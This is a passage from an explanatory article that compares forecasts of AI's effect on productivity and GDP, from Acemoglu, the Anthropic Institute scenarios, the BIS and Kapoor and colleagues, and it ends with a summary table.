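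| Saving on each task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Equivalent fall in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rise in total factor productivity | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Rise in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The modest scenario gives almost exactly Acemoglu's total, but by 2030 instead of 2034. Each of the first three inputs is only 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but multiplied together they make the productivity gain 20 times as large. Forecasters who disagree moderately about each input can therefore reach very different estimates of the gain.

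GDP rises by much more than total factor productivity because the researchers also assume that AI replaces people, instead of assisting them, in 50% of its uses in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. When AI takes over a task, companies need more computers and data centres to do it, and that extra capital raises output too.

The substantial scenario broadly matches forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. Goldman Sachs economists, for example, expected AI to add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Banks earn fees from companies that raise money for AI, and consultancies sell advice on using it, so both benefit when clients expect large gains from it. Acemoglu has no AI products to sell, but he has a public position to defend as a well-known critic of how technology companies develop AI.

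Anthropic gains if investors believe in the extreme scenario. But the researchers assign no probabilities to the three scenarios, and their published inputs show that the extreme one requires AI to do 30% of all the work in the economy by 2030, up from 1.4% in mid-2026.

Nolan reports that in July 2026 Acemoglu was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter about a coming transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The letter urged governments to study AI's economic effects and prepare for them. Someone can sensibly want that preparation and still expect small gains over ten years.

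### When AI does the research

The forecasts of the largest economic gains depend on AI speeding up research. Ordinary automation cuts the cost of existing work once, but faster research could keep producing new gains, including better AI that speeds up research again.

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, which Korinek and colleagues use:

Growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86

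Here the "stock of ideas" means how productive existing knowledge makes people. The exponent, 2.86, reflects evidence that new ideas get harder to find. If the stock of ideas doubles, it takes about seven times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate (2^2.86 ≈ 7.3).

In their model, AI makes the economy richer, and a richer economy spends more on research. Even in the extreme scenario, where research effort rises by about a third, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030, though it would eventually be 10% higher. Research takes time to add up, and much of it still depends on physical work such as running experiments.

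The researchers say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation can reinforce each other. For instance, discoveries in the model don't improve AI itself, so any gain from AI improving AI can enter only through the assumed saving on each task.

If better ideas also produced more AI researchers, growth could accelerate. Under the equation above, it would do so only if every doubling of the stock of ideas raised research effort more than sevenfold. That would be hard to achieve across the whole economy. It might be easier in AI research alone, where a better method can be copied at once to thousands of machines, but an economy-wide exponent can't show whether it is.

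Other models do allow explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes one in which growth can become explosive even with bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI in which AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computing power, and that computing power automates more work. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the model surged more easily than they had expected.

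### The slowest tasks

Economists such as Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper, object that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from those it can. If a job takes 100 hours and AI can do 50 of them instantly, the same people can do at most twice as many jobs, because the other 50 hours remain. If AI does 90 of the hours, they can do at most ten times as many, and if it does 99, a hundred times as many.

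Both sides can use this arithmetic. It explains why economic growth might look ordinary even if AI made great progress on half of all tasks. But it also implies that growth could rise late and suddenly if AI learned to do nearly all tasks, because the last few tasks have such a large effect. The slow work limits growth less if customers can switch to products that need less of it, such as an online course instead of a private tutor.

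Several people in the AI industry expect economic growth to take off soon. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. It also cites an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that mentions growth of 30% a year or more.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject double-digit growth within the next decade. They looked at the idea that people could be ten times richer in 15 years, which requires growth of 16.6% a year and would make them a hundred times richer in 30. According to Nolan, Moll thinks explosive growth needs all of the following:

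- AI spreads through the economy far faster than earlier technologies did.
- People keep buying more of whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand for all the extra output.
- No major cyber incident damages trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

If each of these had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8%. They are probably not independent, since AI that could improve itself might also spread faster, so the true chance would be higher. Moll also thinks people in the industry expect too much because they assume the rest of the economy will change as quickly as their own work has.

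Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet Moll made in August 2026 on whether American GDP per head will rise by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. Moll and an ally staked $240,000 that it won't, and three others, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that it will. If the winners take the losers' stakes, the bet is worth taking for the optimists as long as they think the chance is above 20%. Moll would win even if growth were 8% a year, which would transform the country.

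### What other central banks and international bodies think

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research centre owned by central banks and serving them, holds a very similar view to the Bank of England. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published on 28 June, says AI could raise productivity significantly over the coming decade. It notes that estimates of the gain for whole economies tend to be below 1 percentage point a year, far less than the savings on single tasks might suggest, because companies find it hard to use AI at scale and fit it into their work.

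The BIS has found clearer signs of an effect on productivity in the United States than the Bank has in Britain. American industries more exposed to AI have had larger productivity gains, partly because they hired fewer people. The Bank saw no such pattern across British industries. The difference could mean that American companies are ahead, but the exposed industries also include technology companies that are growing fast because of the AI boom.

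The report also describes a danger that most growth models leave out. If AI replaces many workers, their incomes fall and they buy less. Companies then have less reason to automate the next task, because fewer people can afford their products. In a BIS simulation of this "demand bottleneck", growth rises at first and later drops below its old trend of 2% a year. Interest rates follow the same path, whereas a lasting productivity boom would keep them higher. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios also omit this effect, so they may overstate growth where AI displaces the most people.

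The BIS is at least as worried about share prices as the Bank is. It calculates that the share prices of the largest companies often imply faster long-term earnings growth than even successful technology companies have achieved. It also thinks competition may lead AI companies to invest too much. If four companies each spend $40 billion to win a market worth $100 billion, together they lose $60 billion, even if one of them does very well.

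The BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended in a recession. The railway mania fits the Bank's hope and worry especially well, because railways did a lot for British growth but many of their investors lost money.

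In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the BIS take a similar view, describing the payoff as potentially large but "uncertain and uneven, across both sectors and countries". They add that AI raises both demand and supply, which makes it harder for central banks to tell whether an economy is overheating, an assessment the MPC had to make in November.

The BIS's agreement is reassuring for the Bank of England but not fully independent, because the Bank is one of the central banks that own the BIS, and economists at both institutions read the same studies, including Acemoglu's.

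The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank share some of the Bank's concern about how companies pay for AI. But their warnings about technology companies' commitments and circular financing don't show that either institution agrees with the Bank about when productivity will rise.

### Whether organisations set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on 10 November 2026, is the clearest recent argument for a slow payoff made by people who expect AI to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast society changes.

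Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total drops from 12 years to 8.4, only a 30% reduction. Halving the testing time as well would cut it to 4.4 years.

The researchers think such delays could be shortened, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The researchers accept that the gains could be very large, but think the timing depends on reforms that AI companies don't control.

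They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. In their view, AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer but not at open-ended work, and the gap is growing. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The test covered 2026 models, and the researchers plan to repeat it as models improve.

People at Anthropic agree with part of the Bank's view. Anton Korinek told NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume. Ramp's data fit that view so far. The share of American businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%.

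In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, adoption and capability contribute about equally to the productivity gain between mid-2026 and 2030. People use AI for suitable tasks six times as often by the end of the period, while the range of suitable tasks and the saving on each together also grow about sixfold. If capability advanced just as fast but people used AI for only 20% of suitable work, the productivity gain would be 4.8% instead of 14.4%.

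That is a large reduction, but 4.8% in a few years would still be far more than Acemoglu expected in ten. The gains from very capable AI can still be large even if slow organisations delay most of them. Kapoor and colleagues give no growth forecast. They also have an interest in the argument, since they published it to launch STABL, a non-profit that will study these bottlenecks.

### The forecasts side by side

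The yearly gains in this table are percentage points added to annual growth. Some of the forecasts are for GDP and others for productivity, so small differences between rows mean little. For comparison, the last row shows what British firms told the Bank of England they expect.

| Forecaster | Date | Horizon | Gain a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Ten years | About 1.5 points, output per worker | Businesses adopt AI widely |
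| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 points, total factor productivity | AI makes less than 5% of work cheaper |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Ten years | 1.8 points, labour productivity; later about half that | The whole economy uses the models of 2025 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | December 2025 | Ten years | About 1.8 points, productivity | All suitable work is worth automating, and AI nearly triples output on it |
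| BIS, summarising several studies | June 2026 | Long term | Under 1 point, productivity | Companies struggle to use AI at scale |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | September 2026 | To 2030 | Under 0.5 points, GDP | AI does 4% of all work by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | September 2026 | To 2030 | About 2 points, GDP | AI does 12% of all work by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | September 2026 | To 2030 | About 13 points by 2030, GDP | AI does 30% of all work by 2030 |
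| British firms | November 2026 | Three years | 0.9 points, output per worker | Executives judge their own firms correctly |
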